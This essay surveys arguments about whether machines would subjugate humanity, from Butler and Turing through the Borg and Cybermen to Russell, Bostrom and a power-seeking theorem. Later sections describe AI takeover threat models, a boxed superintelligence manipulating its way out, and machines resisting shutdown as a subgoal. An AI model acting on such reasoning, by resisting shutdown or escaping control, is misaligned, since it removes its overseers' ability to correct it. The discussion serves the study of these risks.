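# Would Superior Machines Subjugate Humanity? The Arguments and the Influence of the Borg

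## What would it mean for machines to subjugate humanity?

Machines would subjugate humanity if people survived under the power of artificial intelligence (AI) and could neither refuse that power nor escape it. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines* that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The best-known depictions of this fear came later on television, with the Cybermen of *Doctor Who* and the Borg of *Star Trek*, part-machine beings who convert their captives instead of killing them. Researchers and AI companies now treat the loss of human control over machines as a practical problem, though the scenarios they mostly consider are rather different from Butler's and television's.

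An AI system is a computer program that does tasks people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or planning a route. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large amount of it. It can then hold a conversation, write a program or work through a proof. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. It takes an action, such as running some code, observes the result and chooses what to do next. Most of today's agents are built around a language model, and few have a body. A superintelligence would be a machine that greatly outperforms humans in almost every domain.

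An AI takeover is an event or process by which AI systems, not people, come to decide what happens in the world. The term describes only who holds power, not what becomes of the people who lost it. Discussions often confuse four quite different outcomes for those people.

### Killed, enslaved, kept or absorbed

Machines might kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect of some other project. Most people would think this worse than subjugation, but it is not subjugation, because nobody would be left to rule over.

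Enslavement is the clearest case. The machines keep people for their labour, or for some other use of their bodies or minds. For this outcome, unlike extinction, we have to assume that people have something the machines want and cannot get more easily elsewhere.

Machines might also keep people and look after them without getting anything in return. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of early writing about evolving machines, found this theme in several stories. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in private rooms where a global Machine meets every bodily need. They have leisure for ideas, but their bodies have withered. In John W. Campbell's *The Machine* (1935), the people under a machine's care decline so far, and worship it so devoutly, that it leaves the planet to make them fend for themselves. Whether such care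 amounts to subjugation depends on whether people can refuse it or leave, not on how comfortable they are. If they could switch the machine off and manage without it, it would be their servant. Forster's characters cannot manage without the Machine, and their world ends when its repair system fails.

Finally, machines might absorb people, making them parts of a machine or of a collective that machines run. When this is done by force, as the Borg do it, it is called assimilation. If people choose it, it is hard to see who has subjugated whom. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, for example, in a 1929 book that Taylor and Dorin discuss, expected people to replace more and more of their bodies with synthetic parts, and welcomed the prospect. Even forced assimilation is subjugation only if the person survives it. If the process destroys someone's mind and puts the body to work, that person has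 died and the machines are using the body as equipment.

So enslavement always counts as subjugation, care and absorption count under certain conditions, and extinction never does. The distinctions matter because an argument for one outcome can be an argument against another. For example, if machines had no use for human labour, enslavement would seem unlikely, but the machines would also have one less reason to keep anyone alive.

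### Butler's letter of 1863

Butler was in his twenties and living in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter, signed "Cellarius", on 13 June 1863. The letter is about 1,500 words long and contains most of the arguments in the later debate.

Butler begins with speed. He treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals, and he compares the distance between the lever and the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, with the slow progress of plants and animals over the same period. He has a mechanism for this too. Among machines, usefulness to people does the work that natural selection does among animals, and a footnote adds that human selection acts more promptly. (The footnote concerns the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. It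 was once a flat base that kept the hot bowl off the table, and Butler offers it as a machine's equivalent of a rudimentary organ.)

He then predicts that machines will, over the ages, make people the inferior race. He writes that people are "daily giving them greater power" and adding a capacity for self-regulation that will do for machines what intellect does for humans. His superior machines are not tyrants, since they feel no jealousy or avarice and "ambition will never torture them", but they will still have "patient slaves" to feed them.

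At that point people will be to machines what "the horse and the dog" are now to people. Butler expects this domestication to be comfortable, and probably an improvement on humanity's "present wild state". He argues that people generally treat their animals kindly because they depend on them, and that machines will likewise depend on people for fuel, repair, the disposal of their dead and above all reproduction, since only people can build them. If mankind died out, the machines would be at least as badly off as people would be without animals.

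Later in the letter, however, Butler calls for "war to the death" against every machine, without exception, and a return to the primeval condition of the race. He argues that any objection that this is impossible proves that servitude has already begun and that people are "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

The weak step in Butler's argument is the inference that machines will be kind to people because they depend on them. People depend on sheep and still kill them. Butler sees the problem and answers that machines "cannot kill us and eat us as we do sheep". This is true, but the argument then rests on machines needing people alive and at work. By Butler's own account, that protection lasts only until machines can reproduce without help, and he points out that machinery in 1863 was already helping to make machinery.

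Butler does not explain why anyone should go to war over a future in which people are probably better off. Perhaps he is thinking of a day when machines no longer depend on people. But the closing lines of his letter complain of slavery and acquiescence and don't mention ill-treatment, which suggests that he objects to the relationship itself, however kind the master. He also describes how machines without ambition could come to rule. More people every day devote their working lives to machines because they benefit from it, and the machines become supreme without doing or deciding anything.

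It is unclear how seriously Butler meant all this. He was not being wholly straightforward when he wrote that meat-eating has, on balance, added to the happiness of animals. His second letter, *Lucubratio Ebria* (1865), takes nearly the opposite view, that machines are extensions of the human body and enlarge human powers. In 1872 he expanded the first letter into "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of his novel *Erewhon*. There, as Taylor and Dorin recount, he answered the objection that machines cannot breed by pointing out that plants need bees for pollination and that only some members of an ant colony reproduce. A society of machines could likewise reproduce collectively, with people in the role of the bees. Butler had also grown gloomier. The machines of *Erewhon* live on people as parasites, exploiting their taste for material comfort, and human bodies may degenerate from lack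 of use.

Reviewers took these chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler denied this in the second preface to *Erewhon* and professed surprise that nobody had spotted the book at which "such an example of the specious misuse of analogy" was aimed, though he did not name it. The phrase describes his own chapters, so Butler, who first compared people under machines to domestic animals, seems not to have thought the comparison sound. That is a reason not to treat him as a prophet, but it does not refute the argument, which others have since made in earnest.

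Later fiction writers kept Butler's premises but varied the ending. Taylor and Dorin found that takeover by intelligent machines was the most prominent theme in the work they reviewed, which runs to the 1950s. Most of the writers thought the evolution of such machines inevitable, and only Karel Čapek gave serious thought to controlling it. In his play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, the robots rise against their makers but do not know the formula for the living material they are made of. The document containing it is all the besieged humans have to bargain with, which turns Butler's dependence argument into a plot. In Laurence Manning's *The Call of the Mech-Men* (1933), robots from another world are amused to learn that people think they are the masters of their technology: "Machine gets fed and tended under that belief!"

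### Turing in 1951, Vinge in 1993

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, applied Butler's prediction to computers in two BBC radio talks in 1951. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the main passages of both. In one of them, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He said they would soon overtake human thought because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people must sooner or later expect "the machines to take control", much as *Erewhon* describes.

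Turing gives reasons to expect that machines would think better than people, but none for his "therefore", the step from thinking better to taking control. He does not describe how the machines would take control or how they would treat people. The only human occupation he mentions is trying to understand what the machines are saying. His prediction of a takeover leaves all four outcomes open.

His other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, is more guarded. Turing says that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel greatly humbled. In this version, people lose their rank but may well keep their freedom. He compares the danger with that of losing our place to the pig or the rat, which nobody worries about because it is millions of years away. He thinks the danger from machines, if it comes at all, will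 almost certainly come within a thousand years.

Commentators disagree about whether Turing was joking. A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2018) took his mention of *Erewhon*, a satire, as a sign that his remark about the pig and the rat was ironic. But the mention and the remark come from different talks, so the mention is poor evidence of irony in the remark. Gonçalves also reads the remark as ironic, but thinks Turing was making a serious criticism of intellectuals who cared more about their standing than about independent thought. On this account, Turing did believe in the machines he described, and hoped that individuals, rather than corporations or states, would educate them so that they would spread power more widely. If this is right, the takeover he described was most threatening to people already in power.

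In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the American mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) forecast that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The "Singularity" is the point beyond which existing ways of predicting the future fail, because the new minds would design still better ones, and faster. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, had described this runaway process in the 1960s and had added the condition that the first such machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge thought this far too optimistic. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

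He did not think that people could lock up a superior machine either. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to release. And if one country banned the research, competition would drive another to build the machine.

Vinge then asks how bad the world after the Singularity could be. Extinction is one possibility, but it "may not be the scariest". "Think of the different ways we relate to animals," he writes. He allows that some of the cruder physical abuses are implausible, but trails off with a "yet". He then describes automation of roughly human ability, rather than captive people. A world of superhuman minds would still have many uses for such automation, inside devices or as components of larger minds. Some of these lesser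 minds might do nothing except process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would today put them in a mental hospital. Vinge says that perhaps none of them would be "flesh-and-blood humans", but they might be the closest thing to humans still around.

So the essay does not forecast human slavery, and it gives a reason to doubt it, because artificial minds made for the purpose do the jobs that slaves might have done. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a revised text of the same essay, omits the remark about physical abuses, so even less of the comparison with farm animals remains. In the best future he can imagine, people become their own successors by enhancing themselves, and the unenhanced are treated benignly, perhaps even given the illusion that they are the masters of "godlike slaves". This could well count as subjugation by the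 definition used above.

Butler's machines are kind to people because they need them, but this reason doesn't apply to Vinge's machines, which need nobody. Vinge can offer only Good's rule that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us. He calls the idea wonderful but admits that it is hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

### How far machines surpass people in December 2026

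Vinge's window has four years left, and his premise now holds in part. In mathematics it holds outright. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes the leading AI systems as superhuman at solving open problems, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share solved in full at 63%, though the model had tried about 4,000 problems to get there. AI agents also now outdo most people at a wide range of coding work. Robots lag well behind. Shipments of humanoid robots quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms, according to Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. Xinhua's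 *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that picking one piece of fabric off another is still a demanding test for them, because too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it. Butler expected machines to need people for feeding, repair and reproduction. Much of that work is physical, and people still do most of it.

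## What do the Borg and the Cybermen do to people?

Butler's machines keep people on as attendants, while the Cybermen and the Borg rebuild their captives as more Cybermen and Borg. Both are cyborgs, organisms with built-in machine parts, and both changed a good deal over decades of television. When they first appeared, neither was mainly interested in converting people.

### The Cybermen

Kit Pedler, the doctor who thought up the Cybermen, studied the retina at the University of London. *Father of the Cybermen* (Salusbury, 2006) traces the idea to the spring of 1963, when Pedler looked out of his laboratory window and daydreamed about silvery beings landing at the foot of the Post Office Tower. That evening he and his wife, also a doctor, discussed what would happen to someone with so many mechanical parts that they could no longer tell their human self from a machine. The question was topical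 because surgeons were using huge heart-lung machines, and some experts wanted to wire amputees' nerve endings directly to machinery.

*The man behind the Cybermen* (We Are Cult, 2016) says Pedler worried that people would swap healthy organs for artificial ones that seemed better, and lose their identity in the process. *From Balaclavas to Jumpsuits* (Geraghty, 2008), a study of the Cybermen's history, adds that Pedler expected such creatures to act on pure logic and a desire to survive, giving up their whole bodies and minds to live for ever.

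The BBC hired Pedler in 1966 as a source of ideas for *Doctor Who*, its series about a time traveller called the Doctor. That year he helped to devise *The War Machines*, a serial in which a computer in the Post Office Tower tries to take over the world. The Cybermen were a separate invention, inspired by surgery rather than computing.

The Cybermen first appeared in *The Tenth Planet*, a serial broadcast in October 1966. It is set twenty years later at a space-tracking base at the South Pole, where the staff see a new planet approaching with continents just like Earth's. Three silver Cybermen with bare human hands seize the base. In TARDIS Guide's transcript of the serial, their leader, Krail, explains that the planet is Mondas, Earth's lost twin, and that its people "were exactly like you once". When their lives began to grow shorter, their scientists and doctors made spare parts for them,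 until they could replace almost the whole body. When Polly, who travels with the Doctor, concludes that they are robots, Krail replies that their brains are just like hers "except that certain weaknesses have been removed", by which he means emotions.

The Cybermen have come to Earth for energy. Mondas has nearly run out and is draining Earth, its twin, and Krail says that nobody can stop the process before Earth is dead. He proposes to take everyone to Mondas, and asks them for their names, ages and occupations. "You will become like us," he tells them, listing benefits that include freedom from disease and protection against heat and cold.

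It is hard to say whether this is an invasion or a rescue. Krail assures one of the staff that they are not going to die, but a few minutes later he tells Polly that "your deaths will not affect us". Pedler's draft of the last episode leans towards rescue. We Are Cult reports that in this draft the Cybermen plan to operate on the Doctor and Polly so that the two can survive the flight to Mondas. Medical treatment that nobody has asked the patients about is probably closer to Pedler's fear than the ray guns are.

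In doctorwho.tv's official summary of *The Tenth Planet*, the Doctor races to stop the Cybermen before they convert Earth's population. This emphasis on conversion fits the later stories better than the first one. In *The Tomb of the Cybermen* (1967), their Controller tells a party of archaeologists, "You belong to us," and says that they will be like the Cybermen. But Geraghty finds that the Cybermen of the 1960s mostly wanted Earth's resources, and that assimilating the human race became their main aim only in the 1980s. By *Attack of the Cybermen* (1985), they fully convert the best specimens among their captives and enslave half-converted people to do menial work. The writers gave the Cybermen a new origin in 2006. John Lumic, a dying businessman in a parallel London, invents them to escape his own death and then forces conversion on everyone else.

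### The Borg

The Borg first appeared in May 1989, in an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an American series about the *Enterprise*, a starship that serves a union of worlds, including Earth, called the United Federation of Planets. In that episode the Borg hardly notice people. Q, a godlike being who has sent the *Enterprise* across the galaxy to meet them, says that they care nothing for conquest or wealth and want only the ship's technology. The first officer, Riker, finds a Borg infant already fitted with implants and supposes that the Borg are born biological and given implants later. Later writers dropped this idea. According to Memory Alpha, a fan-maintained *Star Trek* encyclopedia, the Borg do not breed and add to their numbers only by taking people from other species.

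The Borg began to take people in "The Best of Both Worlds", a two-part story from 1990. Memory Alpha's *The Best of Both Worlds* recounts the first part, in which a colony of nine hundred people vanishes, leaving a crater. A cube-shaped Borg ship then intercepts the *Enterprise* and demands its captain, Jean-Luc Picard, by name. This baffles Starfleet's expert on the Borg, who thought they wanted only technology, and Picard says that "their priorities seem to have changed."

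The Borg abduct Captain Picard and tell him, speaking in one voice, that they want to improve themselves by adding humanity's "biological and technological distinctiveness" to their own. When Picard replies that his culture is based on freedom and self-determination, they call both irrelevant. They have chosen a leader to speak to humanity for them because human societies are "authority-driven". They then rebuild him with implants, and he appears on the *Enterprise*'s screen as Locutus of Borg to announce the end of the Federation. According to Memory Alpha, the Borg continue altering his body in the second part, and a single tear runs down his face as they attach an artificial extension to his arm and drain the colour from his skin.

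The Borg now know everything Picard knew. Starfleet sends forty ships to stop the cube and loses all but one. Picard's crew recapture him, use his link with the other Borg to disable the cube, and remove his implants.

From the 1996 film *First Contact* onward, assimilation starts with an injection of nanoprobes, microscopic machines that travel through the blood and build implants from inside. Picard's earlier conversion, in 1990, is surgical. An assimilated person becomes a drone, usually with a mechanical eye and a tool in place of one arm. A transmitter connects the drone's brain to the Collective, the hive mind in which all the drones think and act as one agent. According to Memory Alpha, the voices of the others overwhelm the new drone and stifle any thought of its own.

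The Borg assimilate others in pursuit of perfection, which they understand as adding whatever is distinctive in other species to themselves. They are therefore selective, and have judged one species, the Kazon, unworthy of assimilation. Their drones ignore strangers aboard their ship until the strangers interfere. When one of their own drones is past repair, the Borg dismantle it and reuse the parts.

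### Who survives, and who started it

Assimilation by the Borg counts as subjugation because people survive it. Picard recovers his memory and character, as do other drones whom *Star Trek* crews cut off from the Collective. But recovery is painful, and some drones who have come to find the Collective's voices comforting suffer when the voices stop. Such a drone would not leave even if it could, so the wrong done to it can't simply be that the Borg hold it against its will. The Borg gave it no chance to refuse assimilation and then removed its desire to refuse.

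Pedler himself asked a harder question about the Cybermen, which is whether someone who keeps all their memories but no longer cares about anyone has survived. The writers have sometimes assumed that such a person has. Geraghty describes the 2002 web drama *Real Time*, in which a converted soldier still remembers his best friend and kills his Cyberman commander to avenge that friend.

Neither fiction shows an AI rebelling against its makers. The Cybermen are the people of Mondas, rebuilt by their own scientists. The origin of the Borg is vaguer. One character calls them a mixture of "organic and artificial life" that has been developing for thousands of centuries, and in *First Contact* their Queen says that they were once much like humans, flawed and weak. Spin-offs complicate both stories. In a *Star Trek* video game, the Borg originate from a space probe that living machines had rebuilt,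 and in the audio play *Spare Parts* (2002), a committee that Geraghty describes as an artificial intelligence governs Mondas. On screen, though, the Cybermen certainly began as a living people who merged with machines, and the Borg apparently did too.

The Borg and the Cybermen take people because they need them to make more of their own kind. A Cyberman is a human being with most of the parts replaced, so making another one takes another human being. The Borg, too, have no other way to add to their numbers. A computer program can be copied, so an AI would not need human bodies to multiply. Anyone who expects an AI to behave like the Borg has to give some other reason for it to want them.

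### What critics have read into them

Geraghty finds several British fears in the Cybermen besides the fear of medicine. In *The Invasion* (1968) they work through Tobias Vaughn, a partly converted electronics magnate who boasts that he built his empire on "uniformity, duplication". Geraghty takes this as a warning about big business, especially American big business. But he also reports that another critic, Alan Barnes, reads the Cybermen in *The Tenth Planet* as soulless communists and the trigger-happy general at the base as America. If the same monsters can represent either side in the Cold War, the plots must leave a lot of room for interpretation.

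The Borg have mostly stood for collectivism. *Resistance is Futile* (Lafond, 2020) is a master's thesis on the fear of technology in *Star Trek*. Lafond connects the Borg's uniformity with American ideas of Soviet society, and the horror they inspire with the loss of the individuality that Americans prize. The thesis quotes another scholar, Christine Wertheim, who called the Borg an "insect-virus-commie-machine". The association with Soviet collectivism can't fully explain their appeal, because the Berlin Wall fell six months after their first episode and they have outlasted the Soviet Union by decades.

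*The Totalitarianism of the Borg* (Gibson, 2022) gives a more exact version of the political reading. It borrows from the philosopher Alan Haworth, who distinguished two ways a state might seek total control. It can restrict what its subjects are free to do, or it can work on their wills until they no longer want to resist. Haworth thought no state could complete the first, since rulers would have to direct every action and every thought. The Borg do this, and they take over the will as well. This reading explains more of the plot than any of the others, and it identifies what is new about the Borg as tyrants. A dictator has to rely on informers and fear, which leave the subject's mind partly private, while the Borg use implants that carry thoughts and so remove that privacy.

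Other critics think that the Borg resemble the heroes. Geraghty cites an argument by Lynette Russell and Nathan Wolski that the Federation also absorbs other peoples, through trade and political union, and that the Borg mirror it. In *Resistance is futile* (Reactor, 2025), the historian Surekha Davies agrees and extends the comparison to present-day AI. The Borg take what is distinctive in people by force and call it progress, and Davies thinks that companies treat writers and artists in much the same way when they build language models from their work. She warns that people could end up as drones under "whoever programs the system", a fear of the people who own the machines rather than of machines that rule.

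In Uncanny Magazine's *Almost Human*, the disability advocate Cara Liebowitz argues that people with pacemakers, hearing aids or powered wheelchairs already live as part machine, and she objects that television keeps casting them as monsters. Lumic, who invents the Cybermen of 2006, uses a wheelchair and life support. The script of "The Best of Both Worlds" describes Picard's altered body as a "hideous mutilation". When his rescuers return without him, one of them declares that he *is* a Borg, judging by his looks, since Picard has not yet spoken or attacked anybody.

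This is a fair account of how the scene affects the viewer. It is less convincing about the plot, since Picard appears minutes later to demand surrender, and his crew would have reason to fear him with or without the eyepiece. Still, the objection helps to identify the harm. A person can have a great deal of machinery in the body and remain free. Assimilation is horrifying because the victim never agreed to it and somebody else controls the machinery afterwards.

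### Other ways for machines to win

Most stories of machine takeover begin with a machine that people built. They differ mainly in what the machine wants to do with people after it wins.

| Story | What the machines are | What they do with people |
|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Artificial workers made from living material | Revolt, and kill everyone except one builder |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Robots made to serve people and guard them from harm | Forbid anything risky, and look after everyone |
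| *Colossus* (novel 1966, film 1970) | An American defence computer | Rules them under threat of nuclear attack, for their own good |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | A defence network called Skynet | Tries to exterminate them |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | AI that has won a war against humanity | Keeps them in pods as a power source, dreaming of ordinary life |
| *Doctor Who* (from 1966) | People who replaced their bodies and removed their emotions | Convert them |
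| *Star Trek* (from 1989) | A collective of people fused with machines | Absorb them |

The table simplifies the plots. Skynet's machines keep some prisoners alive for a while to load the bodies of the others. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" use no weapons, but when their inventor tries to stop them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up content. He loses as much of himself as any Cyberman does, even though the robots are following their instructions to keep people safe.

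Colossus contrasts most sharply with the Borg. It leaves people's bodies and minds alone and wants only obedience, which it gets by holding their cities hostage. In return, it promises an end to war and famine. Its subjects can hate it as long as they obey. The Borg do not need this kind of obedience, because a drone no longer has a separate will.

### The claims in a Borg-style scenario

A Borg-style scenario is a future in which a unified machine collective openly and forcibly absorbs people because it wants their bodies and minds. The scenario combines four claims, any of which could be true even if the others were false. The Borg and Cybermen stories do not follow all four.

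1. The machines want human bodies and minds. Living people must have something that the machines value and cannot make, copy or do without more cheaply. From Picard the Borg get military secrets and a spokesman. From most other people they get a body and whatever is distinctive about the species.

2. The machines act as one. They have a single aim and no factions, so people cannot bargain with some of them against the rest. *Star Trek* weakened this claim when it gave the Borg a Queen in 1996, and it had already shown a group of drones who broke away after one of them learned to think of himself as an individual.

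3. The machines use open force. The Borg announce what they are about to do and invite surrender, because they expect to win. The Cybermen are often less confident. In *The Invasion* they hide in the London sewers and let a human businessman prepare the ground.

4. The machines change the victim from within. Conversion alters what people want, or cuts the connection between what they want and what they do, so that they go on to serve their captors without guards. The Cybermen do this by taking emotions out, and the Borg by putting other people's thoughts in.

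## Would more capable machines have reason to rule over people?

Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things) at the University of Reading, warned in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997) that once machines are about as intelligent as people, people must expect "a life of slavery". He thought the machines would run human farms and might even keep some people as pets. Butler had expected the machines to be kind because they would need people, but Warwick saw no reason to count on kindness. At a scientific meeting in 1995, as Connor reported in *Machines 'could take over planet'* (1995), he asked how people treat less intelligent animals and said that nobody should rely on robots to do better.

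Warwick's later book, *In the Mind of the Machine*, has a chapter set in 2050. In one passage from it, machines keep people as labourers to work on rough ground and in awkwardly shaped spaces. The machines castrate them and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. Hal Finney (1999) responded to this passage in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*, a post to an internet mailing list. Andrew (1999), who reviewed the book for the journal *Kybernetes*, calls the chapter a "worst-case" scenario and adds that Warwick later suggests machines might hunt people for sport.

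### Warwick's argument, step by step

Without the gelding, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People rule the other animals because they are more intelligent, since many animals are stronger or faster.
2. Machines will become more intelligent than people.
3. The most intelligent kind of being rules the rest.
4. People will not be able to switch the machines off.
5. Rulers treat less intelligent beings as people treat animals.

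Therefore machines will rule people, and will work them, farm them or keep them as pets.

Warwick's argument depends on the premise that the most intelligent kind of being rules the rest, though he never says so outright. One of his own examples shows that intelligence is not enough. If a superhuman were born with a thousand times the normal brain power, he writes, people could probably drop this person into the Thames at night in concrete boots and sleep soundly afterwards. Warwick thinks machines would do better than the superhuman because they can spread across networks and because people come to depend on them. A country at war could not turn off its automatic weapons without exposing itself to the enemy's, and nobody can turn off the internet. This is a reasonable argument that people could lose control of machines, but it doesn't establish what the machines would do next.

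Andrew complains that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate. On that definition, it is trivially true that the most intelligent beings can rule, but forecasting that machines will overtake human intelligence then means forecasting that they will be able to dominate people, which needed an argument. On a more ordinary definition, such as skill at solving problems, the forecast looks well supported, since machines already outdo people at many kinds of problem, including chess and Go. But someone still has to explain why that skill leads to rule. Warwick can't use one definition for the forecast and the other for the conclusion.

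Andrew also thinks Warwick compares the wrong sides. A breakaway group of machines would face people working with all the machines that stayed loyal, which makes a takeover look less likely. This is a good point as long as the loyal machines don't share whatever fault made the others break away.

Finney, an American programmer, objected that people in the gulag and the concentration camps had already treated other people much as Warwick describes. He saw no reason to expect machines to be worse, and thought it equally likely that people would enslave intelligent machines. He said the forecast would be plainly racist if it were about an ethnic group instead of machines.

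That comparison is unfair in one respect. Racist forecasts are wrong partly because all human groups have much the same nature, but nobody knows whether machines and people are alike in that way. Still, Finney is right that Warwick gives the machines a motive without explaining where they got it. Finney's examples also leave some of Warwick's worry unanswered, because they show what can happen when one group holds unchecked power over another.

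### The gorilla comparison

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, makes a more careful comparison with animals in *Human Compatible* (2019), which he calls the gorilla problem. He asks how gorillas now feel about the fact that their ancestors, about ten million years ago, accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans.

Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives people power over other species. Since people are going to build machines more intelligent than themselves, he argues, they have to work out how to keep power forever over things more powerful than they are. Russell uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

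Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objects that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many parts and no single scale. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet people still have power over them. Russell's reply works because a machine could have power over people without beating them at everything, as long as it beat them at whatever decided the contest.

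The gorillas' history shows that a species can lose control of its future without anyone intending it. Very few people have ever wished gorillas harm, yet mountain gorillas nearly died out in the 1980s. According to Information Matters, conservation has since brought them back to around 1,000. Their prospects improved because people changed their minds. Protected gorillas are much better off than hunted ones, but they still depend entirely on human goodwill.

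Unlike Warwick's argument, the comparison with gorillas doesn't predict slavery, since people do not farm gorillas or put them to work. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) calls what happened to them "marginalization", which seems the right word.

The comparison with gorillas also doesn't show that machines would want anything that conflicts with human interests. People took over the gorillas' world because they needed land and food, and they had those needs before they had the power to act on them. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on evolution and AI, makes this objection briefly: natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, but it has not shaped AI. The gorillas' ancestors also had no influence over what humans would want, whereas the makers of AI systems have a great deal of influence over what those systems will want, which could help or hurt depending on how well they can use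 it.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In a passage quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that people who fear an AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In another extract, on ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says people make this mistake because intelligence and the will to power, which are separate traits, happen to occur together in *Homo sapiens*.

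Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws, and does not itself create a drive to dominate. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals win social rank and reproduce, so people have come to associate intelligence with dominance. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

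LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. They suggest that the drive for dominance follows testosterone more closely than intelligence. Even among humans, the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

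These arguments work well against Warwick, who assumed without giving a reason that intelligence leads to rule, but they are weaker against Russell. The elephants show that clever animals need not dominate one another, but the gorillas' trouble came from a different species, humans, who didn't need to enjoy dominating gorillas to cause it. LeCun and Zador also say that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". This assumes that people can set a machine's goals accurately, and Russell's central argument is that they can't.

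### Instrumental convergence

Those who reply to Pinker and LeCun usually accept that machines have no natural lust for power, but argue that a machine could still seek power because it is useful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it in 2012 and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom's argument has two parts. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to make paperclips. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Bostrom lists preserving themselves, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, for example, will calculate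 more of them if it keeps running, if nobody reprograms it, and if it has more computers, so it would resist being switched off even if it had no fear of death.

Russell uses this to answer both Pinker and LeCun. He writes that a machine will acquire a wish to survive as a subgoal of whatever objective it has, whether or not anyone builds one in. He thinks a superintelligent machine would also have foreseen that people might try to switch it off and taken steps to prevent this. Warwick thought people would be unable to pull the plug because they depended on the machines, and Russell adds that the machines would have their own reason to stop them.

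The physicist Stephen Hawking summed up the idea by saying that the real risk from AI is competence, not malice. A highly competent machine could harm people without meaning to, while pursuing some other goal. Finney's complaint that machines are unfairly cast as villains therefore does not apply to this version of the argument.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an extreme case in which a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. The machine does this because its only goal is the proof, not because it bears anyone ill will.

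Pinker answers examples like Minsky's by arguing that a system that pursued one goal while ignoring all the others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and then give it power. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argues that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that the machine may know perfectly well that its plan causes problems for people, but if nobody has put those problems into its objective, they are "none of its concern". Russell seems to be right, since con artists often understand their victims very well without caring about them. Whether anyone would build such a machine and give it power is a separate, more practical question.

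### The power-seeking theorem

Bostrom and Omohundro argued informally, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove something similar mathematically. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent chooses the actions that earn the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues ask what such an agent will probably do if we know the states and how actions connect them, but not the rewards.

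Suppose the agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it ends up in a single state and stays there forever, which could represent being shut down. If it goes right, it can pick any one of three other end states and stay there. The agent cares only about the long run, so it will head for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so the agent will go right three times in four. With 99 end states on the right, it would go right 99 times in 100. The agent has no preference for survival as such, but it usually avoids shutdown because staying on gives it more end states to choose from.

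The result doesn't depend on chance. If the four rewards are fixed at, say, 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. The 10 falls on the shutdown state in six of these and on one of the three states on the right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call the full set of assignments an orbit, and when they write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting the reward functions in each orbit.

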